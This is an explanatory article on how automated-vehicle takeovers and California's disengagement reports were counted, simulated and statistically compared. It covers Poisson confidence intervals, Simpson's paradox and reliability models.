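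The danger often peaks after the logged disengagement. Among events with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. In 2,031 takeovers the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, and in 78.5% of these the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. A severity score taken at disengagement would therefore miss the worst part of many events. Braking takes time to work, and the gap might have closed even faster if the drivers hadn't intervened, so these figures don't show that the drivers made matters worse.

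Time to collision is calculated as if neither vehicle will change speed, so it can keep falling even when the braking is sufficient. If *c* is the closing speed and *g* is the gap, a car must slow at *c*²/(2*g*) relative to the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it. Time to collision starts to rise only when the relative braking exceeds *c*²/*g*, twice as much. For example, with a closing speed of 5 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, relative braking of 0.7 m/s² prevents a collision with about 2 metres to spare, but the time to collision falls from 4 seconds to about 2.5 before it recovers. An analyst who sees the fall might wrongly conclude that the response was failing.

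How hard a driver brakes depends on her temperament as well as the danger. If interventions are ranked by braking strength, a nervous driver who brakes hard for a plastic bag scores high, while one who notices a real hazard early and brakes gently scores low, even though the car might have crashed without her. The ranking is therefore biased against the best interventions, which happen early enough that signs of danger never appear in the log.

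Limits in the sensor data also make some events hard to assess. Only 3,662 of the 5,781 screened takeovers had a usable time to collision, since the calculation needs a tracked vehicle ahead. In about 30% of the rapid-closing events that the reviewers examined, a vehicle plainly visible on video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them.

Watching the video helps reviewers judge whether an intervention was necessary, but reviewers disagree. In one study, members of the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, and the two sets of labels matched 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. The reviewers were labelling only the kind of situation each clip showed, which is easier than judging whether a crash would have followed without the intervention.

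Wang and Zhou also compared the car's approach before takeover with a model of how drivers brake. Drivers were more likely to take the car out of assisted mode when it was closing the gap faster than the model predicted. This suggests that many drivers were responding to something the car did differently from a human. Wang and Zhou say their data can't show whether the car would have stopped in time.

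A company with many takeovers can use easily checked indicators to choose which ones to simulate. Suppose it selects 1,300 of 10,000 this way, and simulation shows that 20 of them were necessary. It should also simulate a random sample of the other 8,700. If 1 in a sample of 500 proves necessary, the best estimate is that about 17 of the 8,700 were necessary, nearly as many as the company found using the indicators. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but without the random sample the company would have had no reason to suspect that the indicators had missed any.

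### Training on imperfect takeovers

Developers also have a practical reason to judge interventions, because driving software trained to copy what people did after taking over may learn to brake when nothing is wrong, or to react too late, as some drivers did. Ren and colleagues tried to correct for both faults, using 11,162 takeover segments from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The vehicles' supervisors included ordinary drivers and safety testers.

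Their method first creates alternatives to what happened by moving the human's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the paths that the software had planned. A second model then scores all the alternatives. During training, the best alternative replaces the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover only if it scores clearly higher, which happened in about 34% of cases.

The researchers tested each version of the software on scenes reconstructed from takeovers that they had kept out of training. The original software drove without a collision or another failure in 70.87% of the 587 valid cases. Software trained directly to imitate the recorded driving succeeded in 75.30%, and software trained with the new method succeeded in 81.60%.

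Direct imitation helped overall but made the software slightly worse when another vehicle cut in, with success falling from 86.94% to 84.90%. The new method raised success in these cases to 92.65%. This fits the idea that some human responses were poor examples to copy, although the test does not show whether they were late or unnecessary. Removing the restrictions on which recorded paths could be replaced, so that 78% were, made overall success about two percentage points lower than with selective replacement.

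These results show that takeovers contain useful information even when the driver acted imperfectly, but not how many takeovers were necessary. The scoring model learns to mark down the recorded path before every takeover, on the assumption that something about that path prompted the driver to act. More than a third of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, so a better path often meant a better route rather than an avoided crash. As described earlier, the test is also limited because the surrounding traffic follows its recorded path and can't react to the new software.

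### Can developers judge their own interventions?

A developer that simulates its own takeovers chooses the software version, the behaviour models and the definition of harm, and it benefits when an intervention turns out to have been unnecessary. It could get a favourable result without falsifying anything. Assuming that other drivers react half a second sooner would remove some simulated collisions, as the example of the following vehicle showed. Waymo's behaviour models are proprietary, so outsiders could not rerun its 2020 analysis with different assumptions.

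This is a serious objection to using simulation to decide which events the public hears about, and California does not let developers omit an event from a report because a simulation was favourable. The objection is weaker against simulation itself, because the developer knows its software better than anyone and, without a replay, the only evidence that an intervention was necessary is the opinion of a driver who had a second to decide.

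Independent auditors could address much of the problem. They would need access to the logs and the simulator, and they should choose the events themselves, including some that the developer dismissed as routine. They could rerun these events with slower reactions and see how many results change. They could also test the simulator on stretches of driving in which nobody intervened, by cutting the log at an arbitrary moment and comparing the simulated continuation with what happened. This would show whether the simulator is consistently too optimistic in ordinary traffic, but it would reveal less about emergencies, which are rare in such recordings.

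Developers should also publish both the total number of interventions and the number judged necessary after simulation, along with their definition of harm. Google's 69 and 13 are more useful together than either would be alone. If a company reports the same number of takeovers as last year but half as many simulated contacts, its software may have improved or its simulator may have become less likely to predict contact. Readers who see both figures can ask which happened, and an auditor can find out by running last year's events and driving software through this year's simulator.

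## What did California's disengagement reports show?

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. The state didn't require companies to simulate what would have happened without each disengagement, so the reports show each company's total but not how many of the disengagements were necessary. Journalists, campaigners and researchers still drew conclusions from the totals, as did the companies when the totals were favorable.

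The reports originate in a 2012 state law on automated vehicles. The DMV's rules under that law took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the notes in the California Code of Regulations' *Definitions*, and Autoblog (2014) published their text. Google's first report covered 424,331 miles, mostly in the suburbs around Mountain View, and 341 disengagements, or one every 1,244 miles. Automotive Fleet adds that when the software alerted Google's drivers to take control, they responded in 0.84 seconds on average.

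Testing grew unevenly after that. For 2019, 62 companies had to report, and they drove nearly 2.9 million automated miles in total. The total reached 9,068,861 miles in the year to November 2023, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). It fell by about half the next year, to 4,498,066, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). It then rose above 9 million again. The DMV published the last annual reports on 20 February 2026 and monthly reports on other measures began that August.

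### What the law counted

The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a deactivation of automated mode "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For test vehicles without a driver, the rule covered deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

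Companies had to decide for themselves what counted as a failure. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton explains that modern software constantly checks itself for faults. When a check fails, most software logs a warning or passes the problem to a routine that handles it. During testing, a team may prefer to disengage as a precaution. A company that does this will report many more disengagements than one that lets the software recover, even if both cars have the same faults.

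Companies also had to decide, as in the earlier hatchback example, whether safety had *required* the driver to act, and they had to interpret the word "immediate." Suppose a test car stops behind a double-parked van and can't find a way around it. After 20 seconds, the driver takes the wheel and steers past. The software failed at its task, but the situation wasn't urgent, so two honest companies could disagree about whether to report it.

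Even the California DMV did not describe its definition of a disengagement consistently. When it explained in 2026 why it was dropping the reports, it wrote that the old rule had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the text of the rule is much narrower. Companies are therefore unlikely to have agreed on what to include.

For each disengagement, a company had to report the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, who or what initiated the disengagement, and a plain-language description of the cause. It also had to report each vehicle's automated miles by month. Companies didn't have to report the vehicle's speed, the software version or how serious the outcome might have been.

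A company's first report could cover more than a year, because it ran from the date of the company's permit to 30 November of the following year. A company that received its permit in January could therefore report on 23 months. This probably explains why Uber said in early 2018, according to The Robot Report, that it would not have to file until January 2019.

### What the reports left out

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists what companies did not have to report: driving on private roads or in other states, simulation, tests of systems below Level 3, and disengagements in vehicles operating under a deployment permit. A deployment permit allows a company to offer its vehicles to the public outside a test programme.

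Tesla barely appears in the reports because of the Level 3 threshold. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) notes that the company's "Full Self-Driving" feature counts as Level 2, so Tesla did not have to give the state data on it. For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile automated drive around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. Claims Journal (2018) reported that the company instead gathered data from its customers' cars, using a "shadow mode".

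Less obviously, excluding deployed vehicles removed a company's best driving from the data. Suppose a company drives 10 million miles a year on familiar streets, with one disengagement every 100,000 miles, and 1 million miles in a new district, with one every 10,000. That makes 100 disengagements in each area, so the company reports 55,000 miles per disengagement (11 million ÷ 200). It then receives a deployment permit for the familiar streets. Only the new district remains in its test report, and its published figure drops to 10,000 miles per disengagement, although the cars drive exactly as before.

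By January 2025, three companies had permission to operate commercially outside a test programme. A bill in the California Legislature, *CA AB3061*, would have required disengagement reports from deployed vehicles as well, starting in July 2025. Deployed vehicles were still excluded from the reporting requirement when the last annual reports came out.

### The yearly figures

Waymo's published miles per disengagement rose every year at first, from 1,244 in Google's first report to about 5,600 in 2017, 11,017 in 2018 and 13,219 in 2019. The figure reached 29,945 in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted testing.

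The table compares 2020 with 2025. The 2020 figures come from Crowe. The 2025 figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), for which the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the department's data.

| Year to 30 November | Company | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Waymo | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
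| 2020 | Cruise | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 |
| 2020 | Nuro | 55,370 | 11 | 5,034 |
| 2020 | Zoox | 102,521 | 63 | 1,627 |
| 2025 | Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| 2025 | Waymo | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| 2025 | Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Waymo's disengagement rate worsened by about a third in five years, while the company went from a small service around Phoenix, usually with safety drivers, to a large one without them. This suggests that the rate does not measure the quality of the software. Waymo counts 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, about 91 million of them in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

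The differences between companies were even harder to believe. Valeo, a maker of car parts, came last on Crowe's list for 2020, with 99 disengagements in 49 miles. Waymo's cars drove about 60,000 times as far per disengagement. Some of these programmes had barely begun, so part of the gap was surely real, but a car whose driver had to take over twice a mile would be useless for almost any test on a public road. Valeo may have reported every time its staff switched the system off.

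Apple's figures show the same problem. For 2018, it reported about one disengagement per mile, which Templeton called "absolutely ridiculous". A year later it reported one every 118 miles, despite having driven much less. Engineers rarely make a car a hundred times better in a year, so Apple may have changed what it counted. techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* notes that companies had a lot of leeway in how they reported their data.

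### Consumer Watchdog and the 2025 figures

Consumer Watchdog used the last reports to oppose a robotaxi service that Uber was planning with Nuro, which develops automated driving systems. The group contrasted Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement with the much higher figures for Waymo and Zoox. Its best argument was that Nuro's own figure had fallen by more than two-thirds in a year, from 2,044 miles, and that Nuro had driven a quarter fewer miles. Uber had nevertheless announced plans for 20,000 robotaxis with Nuro's technology.

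Uber was also backing a ballot measure to restrict the fees that injured people can agree to pay their lawyers. Consumer Watchdog argued that this would limit the company's liability for its driverless cars. A company that wants to put thousands of vehicles on public roads should have to show that they are safe, and the little evidence Californians could see suggested that they were not. If the people those vehicles injure also find it harder to sue, the company has less reason to wait until the technology is ready.

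When the department announced the same data, it said the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", a warning it had given for years. Its 2021 version, quoted by CollisionWeek (2021), also advised against drawing broad conclusions about what the technology can do. On that view, even Nuro's decline from one year to the next should not be used to judge its software.

The department is right about the comparison with Waymo. Waymo's figure is about 30 times Nuro's, and a difference in definitions can produce a gap that large. Counting every disengagement, Waymo's Phoenix cars left automated mode at least once every 226 miles in 2019, as calculated earlier. Its California figure for about the same period was 13,219 miles per disengagement, 58 times as high. Different roads may explain part of that gap. But if Nuro reported nearly every takeover in 2025 and Waymo reported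 only those clearly needed for safety, the two companies' cars could have been equally good despite their different figures.

Comparing Nuro with itself avoids part of this problem, because a company is more likely to count the same way two years running. A fall of two-thirds deserves an explanation. The software may have become worse, or Nuro may have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. Nuro was also preparing a new vehicle with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and adapting software to a new car can be expected to cause more takeovers for a while. Before allowing the service to start, a regulator could reasonably have asked Nuro which of these explained the fall.

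Consumer Watchdog weakened its case against Nuro by quoting a RAND Corporation report, which found that vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety. This supports the complaint that Nuro had tested too little, but by that standard Waymo and Zoox had also driven far too few test miles. Nuro's disengagement figure adds a reason for concern, but 157,561 miles are too few to show that its cars were dangerous. The group's strongest claim is therefore that Nuro had not shown its vehicles to be safe.

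Consumer Watchdog had used earlier disengagement reports the same way, arguing in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* that cars still needed human drivers to take control when the technology failed.

### Why Zoox's figure was three times Waymo's

The ranking that puts Nuro last also implies that Zoox's cars were three times as good as Waymo's in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with what the two companies were doing. Amazon's Zoox was still testing its driverless vehicles in Los Angeles in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

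A large driverless service doesn't prove that the cars are safe. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on all US freeways in November 2026 after California barred it from freeways. But the company had far more experience of driving without anyone at the wheel, which its disengagement figure doesn't reflect.

The exclusion of deployed vehicles is a likely reason. Much of Waymo's routine driving was no longer in the test reports, and the remaining miles probably included a larger share of driving it still found difficult. Zoox may also have given its drivers different instructions or read the definition more narrowly. It reported only 20 disengagements in the year, so a few borderline decisions would have changed its figure considerably. With ten more, it would have reported about 40,500 miles per disengagement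 instead of 60,682.

The mileage used to calculate these rates is also open to question. Cars with nobody in the driver's seat covered 36% of all test miles in California in the year to November 2023 and 12% the following year. No safety driver could take over on those miles, so including them can raise a company's miles per disengagement without any improvement in the software. The department provided the 2023 data that Ward analysed in three files, one for tests with a driver, one for tests without, and one for companies filing for the first time. A reader could get different rates for the same company depending on how they combined the files. The three companies in Consumer Watchdog's list account for 4.7 million of the more than 9 million test miles that the department announced for 2025, or about half.

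Disengagement rates also don't show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. Templeton estimates that people have a minor accident roughly every 100,000 miles, while Zoox's cars averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement. But Templeton's figure counts collisions, and Zoox's counts occasions when automated driving ended, most of which probably would not have led to a collision. Zoox's cars could have the same disengagement rate whether they were much safer or much less safe than a human driver.

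### What researchers learned about causes

The written descriptions seemed more useful than the totals because they might show what goes wrong. Ward's review covers several attempts to extract this information. Favarò and colleagues (2018) used reports up to January 2017 and found an average of one accident for every 178 disengagements. They also criticised the regulation's wording and structure for making the data less clear and useful.

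The ratio of 1 to 178 suggests that disengagements rarely end in accidents, but it doesn't show how many accidents the drivers prevented. It also depends on which disengagements companies reported. If they had left out half of them as trivial, the same accidents would have produced a ratio of 1 to 89.

Using data up to November 2018, Boggs and colleagues (2020) found that automated driving systems were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, the opposite of what most people in the industry expected. One possible reason is that different companies drove on freeways and in cities, and they reported disengagements differently. Boggs and colleagues linked disengagements to hardware and software faults, planning errors, the surroundings and other road users, which together cover almost every possible cause.

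Any study that pools the reports gives the most weight to the companies that reported most freely, so the most common causes in its results are those companies' causes. In 2020, Toyota and Mercedes reported 2,382 disengagements in about 33,000 miles, while Waymo and Cruise reported 48 in 1.4 million. A pooled analysis would therefore count Toyota and Mercedes about 50 times as much as Waymo and Cruise, which drove more than 40 times as far.

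Ward's own analysis, of the 6,584 disengagements that 21 companies reported for 2023, used software to group the descriptions. As mentioned earlier, only 312 were different from one another. The method worked in several steps:

1. A program split the 312 descriptions into words and removed common ones such as "the".
2. A topic model looked for words that tend to appear together, and scored each description on ten topics.
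3. A clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into eight groups with similar scores.
4. Ward gave each group a name based on its most frequent words, then counted how many of the 6,584 reports belonged to it.

Ward labelled the largest group, with 3,566 reports (54%), as decisions by the vehicle that departed from expected safe behaviour. Because this group was so broad, Ward split it again and attributed 1,926 of its reports, or 29% of all disengagements in the data, to wrong predictions that led to a poor motion plan. Ward concludes that prediction and decision-making need much more work.

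The conclusion may be correct, since predicting other people's movements is difficult. But the program groups similar sentences, which do not necessarily describe similar events. Companies wrote from templates, and each description appears 21 times on average. If one company with many disengagements used a standard sentence about predictions, its wording could make prediction the leading cause for the whole industry. Another company might have described the same event as a planning error.

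One group that Ward cites tried to turn disengagement reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios. It found the reports very repetitive, and many contained too little information to reconstruct what had happened. The regulation asked for enough detail for a non-technical reader to understand the circumstances, but a stock phrase could apparently satisfy it.

Companies' descriptions of disengagements had varied from the beginning. Comparing early reports for Robohub, Templeton found that Delphi gave real causes and Nissan was very detailed, while others wrote less. Crowe reports that the department first shared data on who initiated each disengagement, along with the location, for 2020. Ward mentions an analysis of reports up to that year that attributed 80% of disengagements to test drivers, but this figure does not show why the drivers acted.

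Researchers also had trouble getting the data. Tan (2022) collected the files in one place in *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports* and noted that the department archived reports more than two years old and required people to request them by email.

### The companies' objections

By 2020, the companies with the best figures were among the strongest critics of the reports. Claims Journal collected their objections that February. Waymo wrote that the disengagement metric "does not provide relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver", its automated driving system. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use. He suggested that companies and regulators would learn more from reviewing large amounts of raw video.

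Chris Urmson, who had moved from Google to run Aurora, was more concerned about the effect on drivers. He said that if a company or the public judges progress by the disengagement rate, the people in the vehicles feel pressure when deciding whether to intervene. He also argued that the quality of automated miles matters more than the rate. Aurora was moving its testing away from public roads and ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day. Of the 39,729 miles its vehicles drove on public roads in 2019, only 13,429 were automated.

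These objections are mostly correct, but the companies did not apply them consistently. Waymo had used its halved rate in 2019 as evidence of progress. In February 2021, about a year after Vogt's criticism, Cruise published a blog post saying it had averaged one "reportable" disengagement every 28,520 miles in 2020 and one every 60,000-plus miles in the second half of the year, with none in the last three months. Cruise called this a tenfold improvement over the same period a year before. Cruise itself decided which disengagements counted as reportable.

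Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in automated vehicles, told Claims Journal that some objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous". Companies complained that the numbers lacked context, but they wrote the descriptions that were supposed to provide it. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive thought the state should fix the reports instead, by defining more clearly when a driver should take over and requiring fuller accounts of how the vehicle behaved.

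Supporters of the reports could also point out that, according to Claims Journal, they were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Arizona and Florida had attracted testing partly because they did not require disclosure, so people there depended on what companies chose to publish. In California, companies had to report even after a bad year. The DMV suspended one company's permit in 2021 for failing to file, and required companies that had not tested to say so.

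This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, but a weaker one for the number California collected. Figures reported on a shared form are not comparable if each company decides what to enter. The state could have kept the obligation and tightened the definition, as Kelly proposed, or asked companies to publish their simulation results alongside the totals. It dropped the count after companies and others urged it to collect data on system failures instead. The DMV said that disengagement reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights".

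## Can rates be compared between programmes or over time?

Even if California had tightened its definition and every company had counted the same way, the rates would still have been hard to compare. Part of any difference between two rates is due to chance, and part is due to the roads driven and to changes in the software or fleet during the year. Statistical methods can measure the effect of chance and, with detailed enough records, correct for differences in the roads.

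### How far chance can move a rate

Analysts usually model counts of rare events with the **Poisson distribution**, which Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe as the typical choice for such data. It assumes that interventions happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate per mile. If a programme expects *μ* interventions over a given distance, the chance of exactly *k* is

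*e*^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

The standard deviation of the number of interventions is the square root of the expected number, *μ*. A programme with an expected count of 100 will therefore usually record between 80 and 120 interventions, while one with an expected count of 4 could easily record 1 or 8.

The same formula gives a 95% interval, which is the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. Zoox reported 20 disengagements in 1,213,646 miles in 2025. If its true rate were one every 39,000 miles, it would average 31 over that distance, and the chance of 20 or fewer would be 2.5%. If the rate were one every 99,000 miles, it would average 12, and 20 or more would be just as unlikely. Zoox's interval therefore runs from 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

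The table applies this method to the California counts in Consumer Watchdog's release and to the 2020 figures for Waymo from Crowe.

| Company and year | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000 to 22,000 |
| Waymo, 2020 | 21 | 29,945 | 20,000 to 48,000 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 740 |
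| Nuro, 2024 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,690 to 2,500 |

Zoox's lower disengagement rate than Waymo's in 2025 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Together they reported 194 disengagements, and Zoox drove 27% of the miles. If both had the same underlying rate, we would expect about 52 of the disengagements to be Zoox's. Zoox reported 20, and the chance of a count that low is below one in a million. Nuro's decline from 2024 to 2025 is also far too large for chance to explain.

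Waymo's apparent decline since 2020, from 29,945 miles per event to 19,234, is less certain. If the underlying rate had not changed, the same test gives about a 6% chance of a difference at least this large in either direction. The 2020 figure is based on only 21 events, so luck may account for some or all of the decline.

A low probability that the difference arose by chance does not show that Zoox's system is safer, because the reported rate also depends on the drivers and the counting rules. If Zoox had driven ten times as far and reported ten times as many disengagements, the interval around its rate would be much narrower, but that would not reduce the doubt about what the companies counted.

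### What zero interventions show

Even when a programme has had no interventions, the Poisson formula gives an upper limit for its underlying rate. The chance of no events when *μ* are expected is *e*^(−*μ*), which falls to 5% when *μ* is about 3. After *n* miles without an intervention, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3 in *n* miles. This is the **rule of three**, and the earlier formula for planted test dangers, 1 − 3/*n*, follows from the same reasoning.

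In 2019, Tesla's car drove 12 miles around the company's headquarters with no disengagements, which showed only that it could average at least 4 miles per disengagement. A company that drives California's minimum of 50,000 miles without an intervention can claim at least 16,700 miles per intervention. In the Motional road tests, TreeIRL needed no takeovers for the vehicle ahead in 268.4 miles. That supports a claim of at least 89 miles per takeover of this kind, still far better than DriveIRL's average of 2.57 miles.

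A count of zero interventions means nothing if the programme drove no test miles. In 2025, Tesla logged no automated test miles in California for the sixth year in a row, according to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026).

A single intervention noticeably increases the mileage a company needs. To show a rate of at most one intervention per 100,000 miles, it must drive 300,000 miles if it has no interventions, 474,000 if it has one and 630,000 if it has two.

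The company must also choose the stretch of driving before it knows the result. Suppose its cars drive 30,000 miles a month and average one intervention every 10,000 miles. Each month has a 5% chance of passing without an intervention, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is 46%. If the company publishes only that month, the rule of three will make its cars look better than they are. Cruise's three months without a reportable disengagement at the end of 2020 may have been partly luck.

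### Two programmes on different roads

The Poisson calculation treats every mile as equally difficult. In the invented example below, programmes X and Y each drive 100,000 miles, but X drives mostly on freeways and Y mostly in the city.

| | X: miles | X: interventions | X: miles per intervention | Y: miles | Y: interventions | Y: miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
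| City | 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 80,000 | 80 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **29** | **3,448** | **100,000** | **81** | **1,235** |

Y goes twice as far between interventions on each type of road, yet its overall figure is almost three times worse. Statisticians call this reversal **Simpson's paradox**. It happens because city driving produces 20 times as many interventions per mile as freeway driving in both programmes, and Y drives eight times as many city miles.

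The remedy is to calculate a rate for each type of road and combine the rates using the same weights for both programmes. With half the weight on each road type:

- X: 0.5 × (9 ÷ 90,000) + 0.5 × (20 ÷ 10,000) = 0.00105 per mile, or 952 miles per intervention.
- Y: 0.5 × (1 ÷ 20,000) + 0.5 × (80 ÷ 80,000) = 0.000525 per mile, or 1,905 miles per intervention.

Y's overall rate is now half of X's, as it should be. Because Y has half of X's rate on both road types, any common weights would give this ratio.

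In real comparisons, one programme seldom has the lower rate on every type of road. Suppose Y had needed four interventions on the freeway instead of one. X would then have the lower rate on freeways and Y in the city, and X would have the lower overall rate only if freeways made up more than 91% of the driving. The weights should then match the roads where the company intends to offer its service, and readers should also see the two separate rates.

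Small counts also make the rates uncertain. Y's freeway figure of 20,000 miles per intervention rests on a single intervention, and its 95% interval runs from about 3,600 to 790,000 miles. There is fairly good evidence that Y is better in the city, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. On freeways, Y could easily be worse than X. Dividing the data further, by weather or time of day, makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer events in each category.

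Common weights also fail when one programme has no miles on a type of road, because there is no rate to weight. They also correct only for recorded differences. If X's city miles are in a dense centre at rush hour and Y's are on quiet residential streets, but both are recorded only as "city", the weights can't correct for the difference. They also can't correct for a difference between drivers, such as Y's waiting longer than X's before taking over.

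Counting interventions per hour instead of per mile also changes the comparison. At 60 mph on freeways and 15 mph in the city, X has an intervention every 167 hours on freeways and every 33 hours in the city. Its hourly rate is therefore five times as high in the city as on freeways, while its per-mile rate is 20 times as high. Either unit is valid, but a comparison has to use the same one throughout.

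California's reports did not allow this correction, because they gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven.

### Intervention maps

More detailed logs make such comparisons possible. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) proposed recording the position of every intervention and plotting it on a map. Their vehicle, a small electric cart, delivered mail on the University of California San Diego campus in the summer and autumn of 2019. It drove 89.9 km in automated mode on two routes.

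A logger in the vehicle recorded its position and when automated mode went on and off. The researchers laid a grid over the map, counted the interventions in each square and divided each count by the highest. They classed road segments as "regular", with lanes and right-of-way rules, or "dynamic", such as alleys and pedestrian walkways. The two routes were similar in length, but dynamic segments made up 22% of one and 58% of the other.

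Interventions clustered at junctions, in busy pedestrian areas and around construction sites. At the entrance to one walkway, metal bollards left about 11 cm on each side of the vehicle, so the driver often had to steer through manually. An overall rate would combine the interventions at the bollards with the rest, even though better prediction of pedestrians would not prevent them.

The map shows the number of interventions in each square but does not account for how often the vehicle passed through it, so a square on both routes can look worse than an equally difficult square on only one. Dividing each count by the number of passes would fix this.

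Paz and colleagues also measured how much driving the human did each time:

| | Automated distance per intervention | Automated time per intervention | Manual distance per intervention | Manual time per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | 414 m | 114 s | 24 m | 13 s |
| Autumn 2019 | 283 m | 84 s | 19 m | 12 s |
| Overall | 380 m | 106 s | 23 m | 12 s |

They describe the figures for manual driving as a measure of "safety driver dependability", by which they mean the system's dependence on the driver. Overall, the human drove about 6% of the distance and 10% of the time. The figures reflect how long interventions last, which a simple count leaves out. A vehicle that needs a brief nudge every 400 metres is closer to driving itself than one that needs a minute of manual driving at the same interval. The figures do not measure how reliably the driver catches dangers, which was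 *s* in the earlier model.

The distance between interventions fell by almost a third in the autumn. The researchers attribute this to students returning to campus, which brought more traffic and more pedestrians. Their explanation is convincing because the routes stayed the same and one safety driver made every intervention, although the software may also have changed. The same vehicle would have seemed to improve if the term had started in the summer.

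### What changes during a year of testing

If a company updates its software every month, its annual intervention rate combines results from twelve different versions. Suppose each of the first eleven drives 10,000 miles with one intervention, and the twelfth drives 10,000 miles with five. The annual figure is 7,500 miles per intervention, but the latest version averages 2,000.

The roads also change. If programme X moves a fifth of its driving from freeways to the city, its overall figure falls from 3,448 miles per intervention to 1,493, even though it drives as well as before on both. Companies sometimes choose harder streets deliberately, which is sensible engineering but makes the published rate worse. One developer, quoted in The Robot Report's coverage of the 2017 disengagement reports, defended its choice of test area by saying "we get better faster" there.

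A regulator can also change the mix. In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. All of its freeway test miles in California would then come from cars with a person ready to intervene, and a comparison of Waymo's rates before and after the restriction would have to allow for this.

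Finally, interventions are not always independent. A car with a badly aligned sensor may need ten in one afternoon, and a closed lane may cause the same takeover every time a car passes. The Poisson calculation treats these as separate pieces of evidence, so its intervals are too narrow. If Zoox's 20 disengagements had come from five faults that each caused four, its interval would widen from 39,000–99,000 miles per disengagement to 26,000–187,000. Even if Waymo's disengagements had also come in fours, the chance of so large a gap between the two companies would be only about 1%.

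### Models that follow each car

Statisticians have methods for events that recur at a changing rate. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, applied them to four companies that had tested extensively in California. They used the state's reports for December 2017 to November 2019, the first that gave the exact date of each disengagement.

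They used a **nonhomogeneous Poisson process**, which drops the assumption of a constant rate. For car *i* on day *t*,

expected disengagements = *λ*₀(*t*) × *x*ᵢ(*t*)

where *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the number of miles the car drove that day, in thousands, and *λ*₀(*t*) is the company's rate per thousand miles, which can rise or fall over time. A car that drives 50 miles on a day when the rate is 0.1 per thousand miles therefore has an expected count of 0.005. The model can handle cars that join or leave the fleet partway through and drive different distances. Because the companies reported mileage by month, the researchers had to assume that each car drove the same distance every day of the month.

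To estimate *λ*₀(*t*), they fitted three standard curves from software reliability research and a flexible curve that can follow more irregular changes. The starting and final rates below come from the best-fitting standard curve for each company.

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Automated miles | Rate per 1,000 miles at start | Rate per 1,000 miles at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | About 0.1 | About 0.05 |
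| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | About 0.2 | About 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | About 10 | About 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

The researchers concluded that the technology was becoming more reliable overall and that Pony AI was improving fastest. But all of Pony AI's disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day. The hundredfold fall may reflect what those two cars were testing as much as better software. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the model many times, giving each car a new random weight each time. Pony AI's results varied widely depending on how much weight those two cars received.

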